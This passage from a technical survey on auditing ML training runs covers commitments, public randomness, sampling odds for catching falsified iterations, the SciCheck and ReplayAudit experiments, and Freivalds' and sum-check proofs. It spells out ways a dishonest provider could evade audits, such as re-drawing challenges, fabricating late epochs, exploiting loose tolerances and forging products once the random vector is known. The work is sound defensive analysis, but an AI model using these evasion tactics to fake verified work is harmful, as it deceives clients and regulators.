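Committing before the audit means the circuit must also show that the weights in the sum are the ones in the committed state. Recomputing an ordinary hash of the full state inside the circuit would bring back the work that the fingerprint was meant to avoid. Some algebraic commitments allow a provider to prove a weighted sum of committed values without hashing them all in a circuit. If the client may see the weights, this proof is unnecessary, because the client can hash the opened state on its own computer. Xia and colleagues work in this setting in ReplayAudit, where the provider commits to hashes of full training states and the auditor later opens and replays them.

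### Drawing the challenge

The client must also choose the iterations after the provider commits, and the provider must not be able to predict the choice from anything it learned earlier. In VeriML the provider receives the batch seed before training. If the client's software also used that seed to pick the iterations, the provider could work out in advance every iteration to be audited, so the batches and the audit choice need separate sources of randomness.

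A client who checks a run for its own use can randomly choose the iterations to audit itself, as in VeriML. That isn't enough when others rely on the result. For example, a company might commission a model and then want to show a regulator that the provider trained it properly. The regulator would have to trust that the company didn't arrange with the provider which iterations to audit.

A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals for anyone to look up later, avoids this. Xia and colleagues chose drand, a beacon whose members produce each value jointly, so that nobody can predict it unless enough of them collude. In their design, the provider finishes the run and seals the record, and the auditor acknowledges the seal, which fixes its time. The auditor then takes the first beacon value published after that time, hashes it together with the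 final hash of the record, and uses the result to choose which iterations to audit. The parties agree on the beacon and the rule for picking the value before training starts, so the auditor cannot wait for a value it likes.

The acknowledgement matters because a provider who could still change its record after seeing the beacon value could keep trying until the draw missed every false iteration. Every entry in ReplayAudit contains a random number, and changing the one in the last entry would produce a new final hash, and therefore a new draw, without any new training. If 10 per cent of the iterations are false and the audit checks ten iterations, about one draw in three misses all the false ones, so a provider with unlimited attempts would need about three. The same problem arises if the parties leave out the beacon and derive the challenge from the record alone.

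Xia and colleagues' prototype draws random numbers locally after the seal, so it does not test the beacon. This does not affect whether a replay exposes a false iteration, but it leaves the timing rules untested.

For SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues suggest another public source of randomness, the hash of the next block on the ledger where the scientist posts commitments. This requires nothing extra, but whoever produces that block may be able to influence its hash, for example by discarding a block and making another. On a small ledger run by a few institutions, one of those institutions might also be the party under audit.

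SciCheck also shows why the scientist must commit to the whole run before any of the draw becomes public. To save storage, the scientist commits at the end of each epoch (one pass over the data), then learns which segments of that epoch the verifier will check, keeps those and deletes the rest. In the experiments, this cut storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would take.

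Nguyen and colleagues warn that this is unsafe when the total number of checks is fixed. Once the last check has appeared, the scientist knows that the remaining epochs won't be checked and can fabricate them. Their experiments used ten checks and 25 epochs. If the checks are spread at random over such a run, the last epoch contains none in about two-thirds of cases, and the last five epochs contain none in about one case in ten. The fixed total helps the scientist even before the final check appears. If nine of the ten checks have come up by epoch 15, only one remains for the last ten epochs, so fabricating one of those epochs carries only a 10 per cent risk of being checked.

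Their tests do not capture this danger. They drew all the segments at the start of each run, and the simulated cheats ignored the draw.

The simplest solution is to reveal nothing until the run is over, which means storing every checkpoint until then. To keep the storage savings, Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding separately for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it. A run of their image classifier has 83 segments, so a probability of about 12 per cent gives ten checks on average. Seeing the checks in one epoch then doesn't help the scientist predict how many are still to come. A scientist who sees that a fabricated segment has been selected could still abandon the run and blame a crash, so the verifier would have to count an unfinished run as failed.

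## How much a random sample of iterations shows

If the provider has committed to its record and cannot predict which iterations the client will check, its chance of escaping detection can be calculated by counting. Suppose a run has ten iterations, three of them false, and the client checks two at random. The first check misses the false iterations with probability 7/10. If it does, six of the remaining nine iterations are good, so the second check also misses with probability 6/9. The provider therefore escapes with probability 42/90, or about 47 per cent, and the client catches it with probability of about 53 per cent.

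For a run of N iterations, K of them false, and c draws without repetition, the same reasoning gives

P(all miss) = (N−K)/N × (N−K−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−K−c+1)/(N−c+1)

This product equals C(N−K, c) / C(N, c), the number of ways to pick c good iterations divided by the number of ways to pick any c. Zhao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, and Xia and colleagues all use this formula. It assumes that every false iteration fails its check, and it depends on how many iterations are false, not on where they occur. A provider therefore can't improve its chance of escaping detection by putting false iterations at the end of the run or spreading them out, only by falsifying fewer.

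Let f = K/N be the corrupted fraction. The first factor is then 1 − f. Every later factor is slightly smaller, because each miss takes a good iteration out of the pool and leaves all the false ones in. The chance of escape is therefore at most

(1 − f)ᶜ

This bound does not depend on the length of the run. If 10 per cent of the iterations are false and the client draws 29, the bound on the chance of missing every false one is 4.7 per cent. The exact chance is also 4.7 per cent for a run of 10,000 iterations, 4.5 per cent for a run of 1,000 and 2.7 per cent for a run of 100. For the same reason, an opinion poll in a large country needs no more respondents than one in a small country.

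Setting the bound to 5 per cent gives c = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is close to 3/f when f is small. For a bound of 1 per cent, c is about 4.6/f.

| Corrupted fraction | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One iteration in 100,000 | 95,000 | 99,000 |

The last row uses the exact formula. With a single false iteration, the chance of drawing it is c/N, so the client has to check 95 per cent of the run for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The approximation would give almost 300,000 draws for a run of 100,000, because it ignores that draws never repeat. It also overestimates the number of checks in the row above if the run is short. In a run of 10,000 iterations with ten false ones, about 2,590 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance, which is still more than a quarter of the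 run.

In the VeriML preprint, Zhao and colleagues consider a provider who claims 100,000 iterations but performs only 70,000. They say that detecting this takes 10 checks for 95 per cent confidence and 14 for 99 per cent. Each figure is one more than the formula requires, which does no harm. They also allow for the chance that a false fingerprint matches by luck, but that chance is far too small to explain the extra check.

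### Who gets caught

Zhao and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 checks per run, reasoning that a provider has to fake a large share of the iterations to make cheating worthwhile. With that many checks, a provider who skips 30 per cent of the work goes undetected 0.5 to 3 per cent of the time, and one who skips 10 per cent goes undetected 21 to 35 per cent of the time. Skipping 10 per cent is still a poor bet if the provider loses the whole fee when caught, because it saves at most a tenth of the computation.

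Random checks are less likely to catch targeted tampering. Su and colleagues' attack, described earlier, needed about a hundred false iterations out of 10,000 for each wrong answer it planted. If the provider plants one such answer, 15 checks catch the provider 14 per cent of the time, and the client would need about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent. If a provider can do the damage in a single iteration, 15 checks catch it about once in 670 audits.

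Jin and colleagues calculated similar figures for a language model with 8 billion parameters. They divided the record into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few iterations, so that a client can check part of an iteration. If the provider skips half the iterations, checking 5 per cent of the blocks has a 99.3 per cent chance of catching this. If the provider alters a tenth of the model's weights in one iteration, the client has to check half the blocks for a 50 per cent chance of catching it. Halving the number of layers per block raises that chance to 75 per cent, because the change then affects two blocks instead of one.

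When one check covers many iterations, the chance of detecting false ones depends on where they are. Suppose a run consists of 83 segments of 50 iterations and the client replays ten randomly chosen segments. If 50 false iterations fill a single segment, the client has a 12 per cent chance of replaying it, but if they are spread over 50 segments, at least one check would almost certainly fail. Jin and colleagues therefore assume that a clever provider puts its changes into as few segments as possible.

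A client may prefer to check a fixed share of the run rather than a fixed number of iterations. If the client checks each iteration with probability π, a provider with K false iterations escapes detection with probability (1 − π)ᴷ, which depends on the number of false iterations rather than their share. Liu and Sharma (2026) replay recorded updates on this principle in *Training Witnesses*. Rare deviations are no easier to catch this way, since checking 1 per cent of a run finds a single false iteration 1 per cent of the time. The number of checks also grows with the length of the run.

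Finding rare deviations takes many checks, and each check adds a chance of rejecting an honest provider. Su and colleagues apply the same counting formula to honest runs, where a replay can fail because of rounding. If one honest iteration in 1,000 would fail, an audit with ten checks wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest runs, and an audit with 299 checks rejects 26 per cent. Su and colleagues plan for a false rejection rate of 0.5 per cent per audit. An audit with 299 checks can meet that target only if fewer than two honest iterations in 100,000 would fail.

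### Reading a passed audit

A detection probability of 95 per cent is the probability that an audit catches a provider who cheats. If a hundred providers each falsify 10 per cent of their iterations, about 95 of them fail an audit with 29 checks. This does not mean that a provider who passes has a 95 per cent probability of being honest.

Suppose a client audits 1,000 runs, of which 900 are honest and 100 have false results in 10 per cent of their iterations. All the honest runs pass, along with about five of the false ones, so only about half a per cent of the runs that pass are false. Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 runs are false in the same way. About 42 of those pass the same audit, along with the 100 honest runs, so about 30 per cent of the runs that pass are false. The share of passing runs that are false therefore depends on how common cheating was to begin with, which the client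 cannot measure by auditing one run.

The answer also depends on what kind of cheating the client suspects. If the 100 dishonest providers in the first example each altered one iteration in 10,000, then 29 checks per provider would catch about one provider in every three or four audits of the whole group, and the client would learn almost nothing.

Passed checks put an upper limit on f, the fraction of iterations that are corrupted. After c passed checks, f is probably below 3/c, in the sense that a run with a larger f would have failed at least 95 per cent of the time. In a run of 10,000 iterations, 30 passed checks put the limit at about 10 per cent, or 1,000 corrupted iterations, and 300 put it at about 1 per cent, or 100 corrupted iterations.

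Repeated audits help against a provider who cheats habitually. A provider who falsifies 1 per cent of the iterations in every run has a 75 per cent chance of passing 29 random checks in one run, but only a 5 per cent chance of passing 29 checks in each of ten runs. Repeated audits don't help a client whose one important model contains a backdoor.

### An experiment with fabricated runs

Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with real training runs when they tested SciCheck in November 2026. Their main experiment used 1,620 runs of three small networks: one that classifies particle-physics data, one that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and restore images of handwritten digits. They trained each network in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and used three random seeds for each size, which gave 27 set-ups. In each set-up, a verifying scientist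 judged 15 honest runs and 45 dishonest ones.

The verification has two parts. The verifying scientist first trains a model under the same blueprint and uses it to build a statistical judge, which looks for anomalies in the gradient statistics that the other scientist reports for every iteration. The verifying scientist then spot-checks ten segments, as described earlier.

In other runs, besides those with corrupted training data described earlier, the scientist reversed the signs of 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the gradient values in every iteration. SciCheck rejected all of these too, because every segment of such a run fails.

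The remaining dishonest scientists trained honestly for the first 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the iterations and fabricated the rest. They copied the statistics of their last real epoch, with a little noise added, and entered their last real checkpoint as both the start and the end of every fabricated segment. The corrupted fraction is therefore 10, 30 or 50 per cent, and the formula predicts that at most 35, 3 and 0.1 per cent of these runs, respectively, should pass ten checks. Depending on the network, 31 to 49 per cent passed with 10 per cent of the run fabricated, 2 to 4 per cent passed with 30 per cent fabricated, and none passed with 50 per cent fabricated.

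The 49 per cent comes from the cat-and-dog classifier, where 22 of 45 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each pass and found that in 21 of them the ten draws had missed every fabricated segment. The exact chance of that was 30 per cent, so it should have happened in 13 or 14 of the 45 runs. If the draws were independent, chance alone would produce an excess this large in only slightly more than one in a hundred such experiments. But with three networks and three fabricated shares, one odd result isn't strong evidence against the formula.

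In the 22nd run, the audit did draw a segment with fabricated iterations. The scientist had stopped training after 35 of that segment's 50 iterations. The spot-check measures the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights at the end of a segment, as a share of the distance the weights moved during it. A segment with no training scores 1. This one scored 0.58, and it passed because the tolerance in that set-up was 0.65.

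The tolerance was this loose because the image network's calculations on a GPU do not repeat exactly. Across the set-ups for this network, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A scientist who knew about it might exploit it. If stopping after 35 of 50 iterations scores about 0.58 in other segments too, a scientist could do so in every segment, save 30 per cent of the work and pass every check, however many segments the verifier draws. Nguyen and colleagues tested only one way of fabricating a run, which was different from this one. The formula counts only iterations or segments that would fail the check, so f leaves out anything the check tolerates.

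The statistical judge did not reliably detect fabrication. When given one fabricated and one honest run, the judge and the two standard anomaly detectors that the researchers tried identified the fabricated one at most 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judge was better at detecting reversed signs. It relies mainly on how far the gradient values agree in direction, measured as the square of their average divided by the average of their squares. Reversing 10 per cent of the signs cuts this measure to 64 per cent of its honest value, and reversing 30 per cent cuts it to 16 per cent. The judge rejects a run if the measure is below 40 per cent of the verifier's own figure, so it reliably caught the stronger attacks but missed most or all of the weakest ones. The spot-check also caught the weakest attacks.

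The spot-check alone did as well as the full procedure on two of the networks and slightly better on the image classifier, where the judge rejected some honest runs. It is also by far the faster part. For the middle-sized image classifier, training took 7 seconds, repeating ten segments took 0.9 seconds, and the complete verification took 12 seconds. Across all sizes and networks, verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier has to train a full reference model. One reference model can be used to verify several runs under the same blueprint, which would reduce the average time per run. The verifier also uses the reference run to set the tolerance, but that probably doesn't require a full-length run.

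Ten checks had a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of catching a scientist who tampered with one segment, depending on how many segments the run had. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking 29 segments to catch 95 per cent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated, the same number as in the table above. At their speeds, those checks would take one to four seconds.

### Aiming the checks

Uniform draws rarely find rare deviations, so an auditor might do better to check iterations that look suspicious. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. For each epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved in each interval and replays the intervals with the largest moves. Jia and colleagues argue that honest training tends to move in small steps, while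 someone forging a history for a stolen model has to get from a plausible start to the stolen weights, and a large jump along the way would expose the forgery.

A provider who skips iterations, by contrast, may record the same weights before and after them. The change in weights is then zero, so that stretch ranks last. The rule is also deterministic, so a provider who knows it can compute the largest updates honestly and falsify the others. Nguyen and colleagues cite later work in which attackers built records that passed this kind of check with less work than honest training takes.

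Targeting checks is safer when the auditor bases them on where a deviation must appear, rather than on what the provider reports. Poisoned data, for example, must enter the network at its first layers. Jin and colleagues consider an attack from earlier research whose 1,401 poisoned samples would touch at least 22 of the blocks that receive the data. Checking a tenth of those input blocks has a 90 per cent chance of catching the attack, without checking any blocks deeper in the network. As with a random draw, the client must not reveal this preference before the provider commits. Checking input blocks doesn't help against a provider who alters the weights directly, since that can happen in any layer.

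In ReplayAudit, also from November 2026, Xia and colleagues use both suspicion scores and random selection to choose which iterations to check. The provider's committed record includes the loss and the size of the weight update for each iteration. The auditor calculates how much the loss changed from the previous iteration, then measures how far this change and the update size each lie from their medians, in units of their typical spread. The suspicion score is the sum of these two distances. The 15 per cent of iterations with the highest scores receive about 80 per cent of the checks. The auditor draws the remaining checks from all iterations not yet chosen.

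Let H be the size of the high group and K_H the number of false iterations in it, and let the auditor make c_H draws from that group and c_R from the rest. The chance of drawing at least one false iteration is

P(hit) = 1 − [C(H−K_H, c_H) / C(H, c_H)] × [C(N−c_H−K, c_R) / C(N−c_H, c_R)]

The first bracket is the chance that all the draws from the high group miss, and the second is the chance that all the others miss. In one of Xia and colleagues' cases, a run of 100 iterations has five false ones, two of which are in the high group, the 15 most suspicious iterations. Ten of the 12 checks go to the high group and have a 9.5 per cent chance of missing both. The other two checks have an 89 per cent chance of missing. The chance that all 12 miss is therefore 8.5 per cent, so they find at least one false iteration 91.5 per cent of the time. Uniform sampling needs 37 checks to get above 90 per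 cent.

Xia and colleagues calculated such budgets for three dishonest training runs of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In two runs the provider quadrupled the learning rate in some iterations, and in the third it skipped updates. They then timed full audits of those sizes on an honest run, so that no audit would end early with a rejection.

| Deviation | False iterations in the high group | Uniform checks | ReplayAudit checks | Median audit time |
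|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4, five iterations | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s → 135 s (−49%) |
| Learning rate × 4, ten iterations | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s → 63 s (−67%) |
| Skipped updates, five iterations | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s → 365 s (+38%) |

None of the skipped updates looked suspicious enough for the high group. The auditor checks all 15 iterations in that group, finds nothing, and needs another 31 checks among the remaining 85. One likely reason the skipped updates ranked low is that update sizes vary a lot in an honest run as the learning rate falls, so an update of zero doesn't stand out.

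Making fewer checks reduces the audit time by a smaller proportion than the number of checks. In the first row, the auditor makes a third as many checks but still needs half the time. Loading the model takes the same time however few checks follow, and each check has to replay everything since the last checkpoint, and sometimes the interval before that checkpoint too. The percentages are rough because most medians rest on three audits of the same training run, and the jobs shared a machine. With a budget of two checks, one audit took 45 seconds and two others took about 250.

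A more serious limitation is that Xia and colleagues set the budgets using the attack labels. They knew how many iterations were false and how many of those were in the high group, which an auditor never knows. Suppose an auditor planned for altered learning rates and made 12 checks, but the attack was skipped updates. Ten of the checks would go to a group with no false iterations, and the other two would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five false iterations. Twelve uniform checks would have had a 48 per cent chance.

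Longer runs with a 7-billion-parameter model showed the same split. Over 200 iterations, the high group contained three of the five altered learning rates with each of three random seeds, and the auditor needed 19 checks instead of 74. For skipped updates, the high group contained none, one and none of the five, and the auditor needed 92, 33 and 92 checks.

The provider also reports the values used to rank the iterations. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the false iterations with smoother ones, the high group no longer contained any of those iterations, and the budget rose to 92 even for learning-rate changes. Smoothing makes the auditor less likely to replay a false iteration, but if the auditor does replay it, the smoothed value is itself a violation. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the provider reported an update size of zero for iteration 35, the auditor's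 replay gave 0.085, and the audit rejected the run.

These budgets count only direct draws of a false iteration, but replaying from the last checkpoint to a drawn iteration can also expose a false one along the way. With 200 iterations, five of them false, and a checkpoint every five iterations, ten uniform draws select a false iteration directly 23 per cent of the time but replay one 55 per cent of the time. Those ten draws require about 30 iterations of replay, and 30 separate checks of single iterations would find a false one about as often, 56 per cent of the time. For skipped updates, ReplayAudit's ten draws covered a false iteration in 15, 55 and 38 per cent of cases, so they did no better than uniform draws in any of the three runs.

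An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect could first draw the full uniform sample and then add a few suspicious iterations. Detection is then at least as likely as under uniform sampling alone, whatever the provider reports. This saves no time, however, because the savings that Xia and colleagues measured come from leaving out most of the uniform draws.

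## Checking matrix multiplication cheaply

When the client checks a sampled iteration with a proof, most of the circuit is matrix multiplication. Zhao and colleagues test VeriML on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its first layer takes images of 784 pixels and has 128 outputs, each a weighted sum of all the pixels. For a batch of 128 images, the layer computes 16,384 sums of 784 terms each, which takes 12,845,056 multiplications. The network then applies a non-linear function once to each of the 16,384 sums. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, found a similar imbalance in VGG16, a much larger image classifier, where non-linear functions took about 1.5 per cent of the computation.

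The layer multiplies a batch X, with one image per row, by a weight matrix W. Both change between iterations, so the circuit has to treat them as variables, and each of the 12.8 million multiplications becomes a constraint.

The backward pass needs more products of the same size. Let E hold the error at each output for each image. The product XᵀE gives the gradients of the weights (the T means that rows and columns are swapped), and EWᵀ passes the errors down to the layer below. The first layer has nothing below it to train, so it needs only XᵀE. The digit network has two further layers, with 128 and 10 outputs. One iteration therefore takes eight matrix products, with about 32.5 million multiplications.

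### Freivalds' check

If the provider supplies the product of two matrices as part of the witness, the circuit only has to check it, not compute it. Rusins Freivalds described a quick way to do this in 1977. His test of whether AB = C uses a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. Since Br is a vector, neither side requires multiplying two matrices. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the check takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³.

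Take the two examples from the introduction, with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1), as the rows of A. Let the first column of B be the weights used there, (1, 0), and add a second output with weights (2, 1). The correct product has the rows (1, 4) and (3, 7). Suppose the provider claims (1, 4) and (3, 8), with one wrong entry, and the random vector is (2, 3):

- Br = (1·2 + 2·3, 0·2 + 1·3) = (8, 3)
- A(Br) = (1·8 + 2·3, 3·8 + 1·3) = (14, 27)
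- Cr = (1·2 + 4·3, 3·2 + 8·3) = (14, 30)

The second entries differ by 3, so the check exposes the error. The difference equals the second entry of r, so this false product would have passed only if that entry had been zero, which happens one time in seven in a field with seven elements.

The same reasoning works for any false product. Let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has some non-zero entry, say in row j and column k. The check passes only if Dr is zero everywhere, including in row j:

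Dⱼ₁r₁ + Dⱼ₂r₂ + … + Dⱼₙrₙ = 0

Because Dⱼₖ is not zero, exactly one value of rₖ solves this equation once the other entries of r are fixed. The verifier draws rₖ at random from all |F| elements of the field, so it picks that value with probability 1/|F|. The other rows can only make detection more likely, so a false product passes with probability at most 1/|F|. In VeriML's 254-bit field, this bound is about 1 in 10⁷⁶.

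If the verifier chooses each rₖ from only zero and one, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the check may miss a false product half the time. Repeating it twenty times with fresh vectors reduces that chance to about one in a million.

### What the check saves in a circuit

Multiplying by a fixed number adds almost nothing to a circuit, so the saving depends on whether r is a constant or a variable. If r is a constant, only the multiplication of X by Wr counts, which takes 128 × 784 = 100,352 constraints. If r is a variable, the multiplications for Wr and Cr count too, which brings the total to one for every entry of the three matrices, or 217,088.

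The check also works with r on the left, comparing (rA)B with rC, as in *Maverick* (2026). When r is a constant, multiplying from one side can take much less computation than multiplying from the other. The table uses the side that takes less computation for each product.

| Products in the digit network, batch of 128 | Direct | r constant | r variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, forward (XW) | 12,845,056 | 100,352 | 217,088 |
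| First layer, weight gradients (XᵀE) | 12,845,056 | 16,384 | 217,088 |
| All eight products | 32,473,088 | 169,728 | 638,464 |

The saving comes from having many examples in a batch. For a single example, the product is a vector times a matrix, and *Maverick* points out that checking it takes about as much work as computing it. (In a circuit with a constant r the check would still help, because most of that work is multiplication by constants.)

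### An early use: Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh's system, Slalom, uses Freivalds' check to speed up computation that relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE). Their TEE, on an Intel processor, was slow and had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. Slalom sends every linear layer to an untrusted GPU in the same machine, checks the returned product inside the TEE, and computes the non-linear functions there. For square matrices of up to 2,048 rows, checking a product was four to eight times as fast as computing it in the TEE. Image classifiers processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second with Slalom as they did running entirely in the TEE.

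Slalom only runs trained models, so the weights don't change. The TEE can compute Wr once and use it for every later input, which leaves one multiplication for each input and output value of a layer. Reusing Wr is safe because r is kept secret from the GPU. In training, the weights change after every batch, so the TEE would have to recompute Wr each time. Tramèr and Boneh note that the check would also work for the backward pass, but they leave training as an open problem.

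### Two assumptions in VeriML

Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a false product passes at 1/(s+1), where s is the size of the field. (The proof above gives 1/s, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.) For an iteration with β products they give (1/(s+1))^β, which is right only if all β products are false. If a provider falsifies one of eight products, only that one has to escape detection, so the chance of passing stays at about 1/s.

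In a 254-bit field, both figures are negligible. But some recent proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, according to Xia and colleagues. With 31 bits, one false product passes about once in two billion attempts, while the formula for eight products gives once in 10⁷⁴. A field size chosen by that formula would be far too small.

The other, more serious assumption in the proof of Freivalds' check is that r is still random once C is fixed. In the example, the correct second row (3, 7) gives 3·2 + 7·3 = 27. A provider who knows that r is (2, 3) can claim (6, 5) instead, because 6·2 + 5·3 is also 27.

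VeriML keeps r secret during training. The client puts r into the circuit as a constant and sends the circuit only after the provider has committed to fingerprints of the states before and after each iteration. But these fingerprints don't cover the matrix products computed in between. The provider supplies those products as part of the witness, after it has received the circuit and can read r.

A model with a single layer and two outputs shows how the provider could use this. Suppose that during training it made up the predictions for the second example as (5, 4) instead of computing (3, 7). It then calculated the gradients correctly from the made-up predictions and committed to the resulting weights. The client draws this iteration and sends a circuit with r = (2, 3) for the check of the predictions and r = (1, 1) for the check of the gradients. The provider now needs predictions (a, b)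 that pass both:

2a + 3b = 27 and a + b = 9

The first equation comes from the correct predictions and the second from the made-up ones. The solution is (0, 9), which matches neither. Yet both checks pass, and the circuit ends at the false weights that the provider committed to. Since the provider could have made up any predictions, it could have trained the model towards any answer, even in an iteration that the client checked.

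With 128 outputs, each example has 128 unknowns and still only two equations. If the circuit limits the size of each entry, the provider has to search for small solutions, but there will be many of them. In a network with several layers, the false values also pass through non-linear functions, which makes the equations harder to solve. The preprint doesn't consider the attack, so it gives no reason to think they are too hard to solve.

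### Fixing the products first

The following remedy is inferred from the proof of Freivalds' check and is not part of VeriML. After the client draws an iteration, the provider recomputes it from the recorded state and commits to its eight products, about 185,000 numbers for the digit network. The client draws r only after this commitment. The provider must then prove that the committed products pass the check and lead from one recorded state to the next. This adds no work during training, because the provider needs the products only for the iterations that the client draws.

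The client can no longer build r into the circuit in advance, so r becomes a variable. This raises the count for the eight products from 169,728 to 638,464, still about a fiftieth of the direct count, but lets the client use the same circuit and keys for several jobs. With a constant r, the client needs new keys for each job because the provider knows r after the first audit. Generating the keys for the digit network took 33 seconds.

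The two parties could also derive r by hashing the commitment, which saves a round of messages. A provider could then keep changing the commitment until it got a favourable r, just as it could if the choice of iterations were derived from the record alone. This would take about 10⁷⁶ attempts with r in a 254-bit field. In a 31-bit field it would take only about two billion, which is feasible, so the circuit would have to repeat the check with several vectors.

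Linking the commitment to the proof is the difficult part. Hashing 185,000 numbers inside the circuit would undo much of the saving, so the proof system has to let the prover commit to part of the witness before r is known. In *MIRAGE*, Kosba, Papadopoulos and colleagues study the general problem of producing short proofs for algorithms that use random numbers.

### The sum-check protocol

Even with Freivalds' check, the circuit needs a constraint for every matrix entry when the random vector r is a variable. Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) shows how to prove that a matrix product is correct without turning the multiplications into constraints. It uses the sum-check protocol, a 1992 method for proving that a long sum has a claimed value.

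The verifier first reduces the product to one number by combining its rows and columns with random weights. For 2 × 2 matrices, it draws two random numbers, say 3 and 2. The first gives the row weights (1 − 3, 3) = (−2, 3), and the second gives the column weights (1 − 2, 2) = (−1, 2). In the earlier example, these weights reduce the correct product to 19. They also combine the rows of A into (7, −1) and the columns of B into (3, 2). Multiplying these two vectors gives the same number, 7·3 + (−1)·2 = 19.

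With large matrices this sum has many terms, so the provider proves its value instead. It sends a polynomial that gives the first term at t = 0 and the second at t = 1:

g(t) = (7 − 8t)(3 − t) = 21 − 31t + 8t²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 21 − 2 = 19. It then draws a random t, say 5, and compares g(5) = 66 with the value it computes directly from A and B, (7 − 40)(3 − 5) = 66. If the provider had claimed 8 instead of 7 in the product, the combined value would be 25, and g would have to be a different polynomial to give that sum. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at most at two points, so a random t almost certainly exposes the false one.

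In a longer sum, each round halves the number of terms. The digit network's first layer has 784 terms, which the provider pads with zeros to 1,024, so the protocol takes ten rounds of three numbers each. Liang and colleagues explain that the provider's tables also halve each round, so the total work stays roughly proportional to their original size. According to *Sable* (2026), a product of an m × k and a k × n matrix takes on the order of mk + kn field operations once the provider has combined the rows and columns. For the first layer, mk + kn is 200,704, close to the number of constraints in Freivalds' check with a variable r, but these operations are plain arithmetic and don't involve the cryptographic work that a SNARK requires for each constraint.

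In Thaler's experiment, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 9.11 seconds using finite-field arithmetic, or 2.17 seconds using ordinary integers. Generating the proof added 0.03 seconds. The verifier took 0.67 seconds, most of it spent reading the matrices.

Freivalds' check adds no work for the party that computes the product, but the verifier needs to have the product. Sum-check reduces a claim about a product to a claim about the two matrices that were multiplied, which the verifier can pass back to the previous step. Thaler's example is repeated squaring of a matrix, where the verifier sees only the first and last matrices. In a neural network, the verifier repeats this layer by layer until the claims concern only the data and the committed weights. The ordering problem doesn't arise within the protocol, because the verifier draws each random number after receiving the message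 that the number tests.

Zhao and colleagues knew of the method but decided against it because making it zero-knowledge is complicated. Later researchers have made it zero-knowledge, and most proof systems for large models now use sum-check, according to Xia and colleagues. Most of the remaining computation is in the commitments. In one hash-based scheme they cite, committing to 268 million numbers and proving one claim about them took 463 seconds on a server processor.

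### A matrix product in one equation

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, reduces a matrix product to a single equation with one random number z. The method comes from an earlier system, zkVC. Each entry of the result gets its own power of z, and for 2 × 2 matrices the equation is

C₁₁ + zC₁₂ + z²C₂₁ + z³C₂₂ = (A₁₁ + z²A₂₁)(B₁₁ + zB₁₂) + (A₁₂ + z²A₂₂)(B₂₁ + zB₂₂)

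With z = 2, the correct product from the example gives 1 + 8 + 12 + 56 = 77 on the left and 13·5 + 6·2 = 77 on the right. The false entry 8 would make the left side 85. If z is a constant and multiplications by constants aren't counted, the right side has only one multiplication per column of A. That is 784 multiplications for the digit network's first layer, compared with 100,352 for Freivalds' check.

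Additions and constants also add to the work in Wang's proof system, so the saving is smaller. One product in the language model DeepSeek-V3 multiplies a 24 × 7,168 matrix by a 7,168 × 512 matrix. Computing it directly takes 88 million multiplications, and the method reduces the number of constraints to the order of 3.8 million. Proving this one product still took 204,138 seconds, or almost 57 hours, on a desktop processor. Checking the proof took about a third of a second. Thaler's protocol added 0.03 seconds to a product twelve times as large, but it hid nothing and did not commit to the matrices.

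About 95 per cent of Wang's proving time went into the weight matrix, which the provider also has to hash so that the client can match it to the committed model. Wang suggests reusing this part of the proof for later inputs. In training, this would work only for weights that stay fixed, such as the base model in low-rank fine-tuning. Reuse also means keeping the same z, and a provider that knows z before claiming the next product can forge that product, just as it can with a known r.

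### Rounding

All of these methods test for exact equality, which rounding breaks. With a scale of ten, 1.2 × 1.4 becomes 12 × 14 = 168, which represents 1.68. If an honest provider rounds this to 1.7 and enters 170, the product is off by 2. Freivalds' check multiplies that 2 by a random entry of r, and the result can be any number in the field. The client can't allow for rounding by accepting small differences between the two sides, because the size of the difference doesn't indicate the size of the error.

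The check therefore has to use the exact product, with rounding afterwards. Tramèr and Boneh multiply all inputs and weights by 256 and round them to whole numbers, and the GPU returns the exact product. The TEE checks the product, then scales it back and rounds it. They calculate modulo a prime just below 2²⁴, and this prime has to be larger than any value in the network. The models' accuracy fell by less than half a per cent.

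VeriML doesn't use a TEE for the rounding, so the proof has to cover it. Zhao and colleagues propose shortening the products before they enter the circuit and checking that "the two results" differ by less than the last digit kept. If "the two results" means the two sides of Freivalds' check, honest providers would fail for the reason just given. If it means each exact entry and its shortened version, the method works, but the circuit needs a comparison for every entry. At 34 constraints per comparison, the first layer's 16,384 outputs would need 557,056 constraints, more than twice as many as checking the product itself with a variable r.

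## Putting the rest of a training iteration into a circuit

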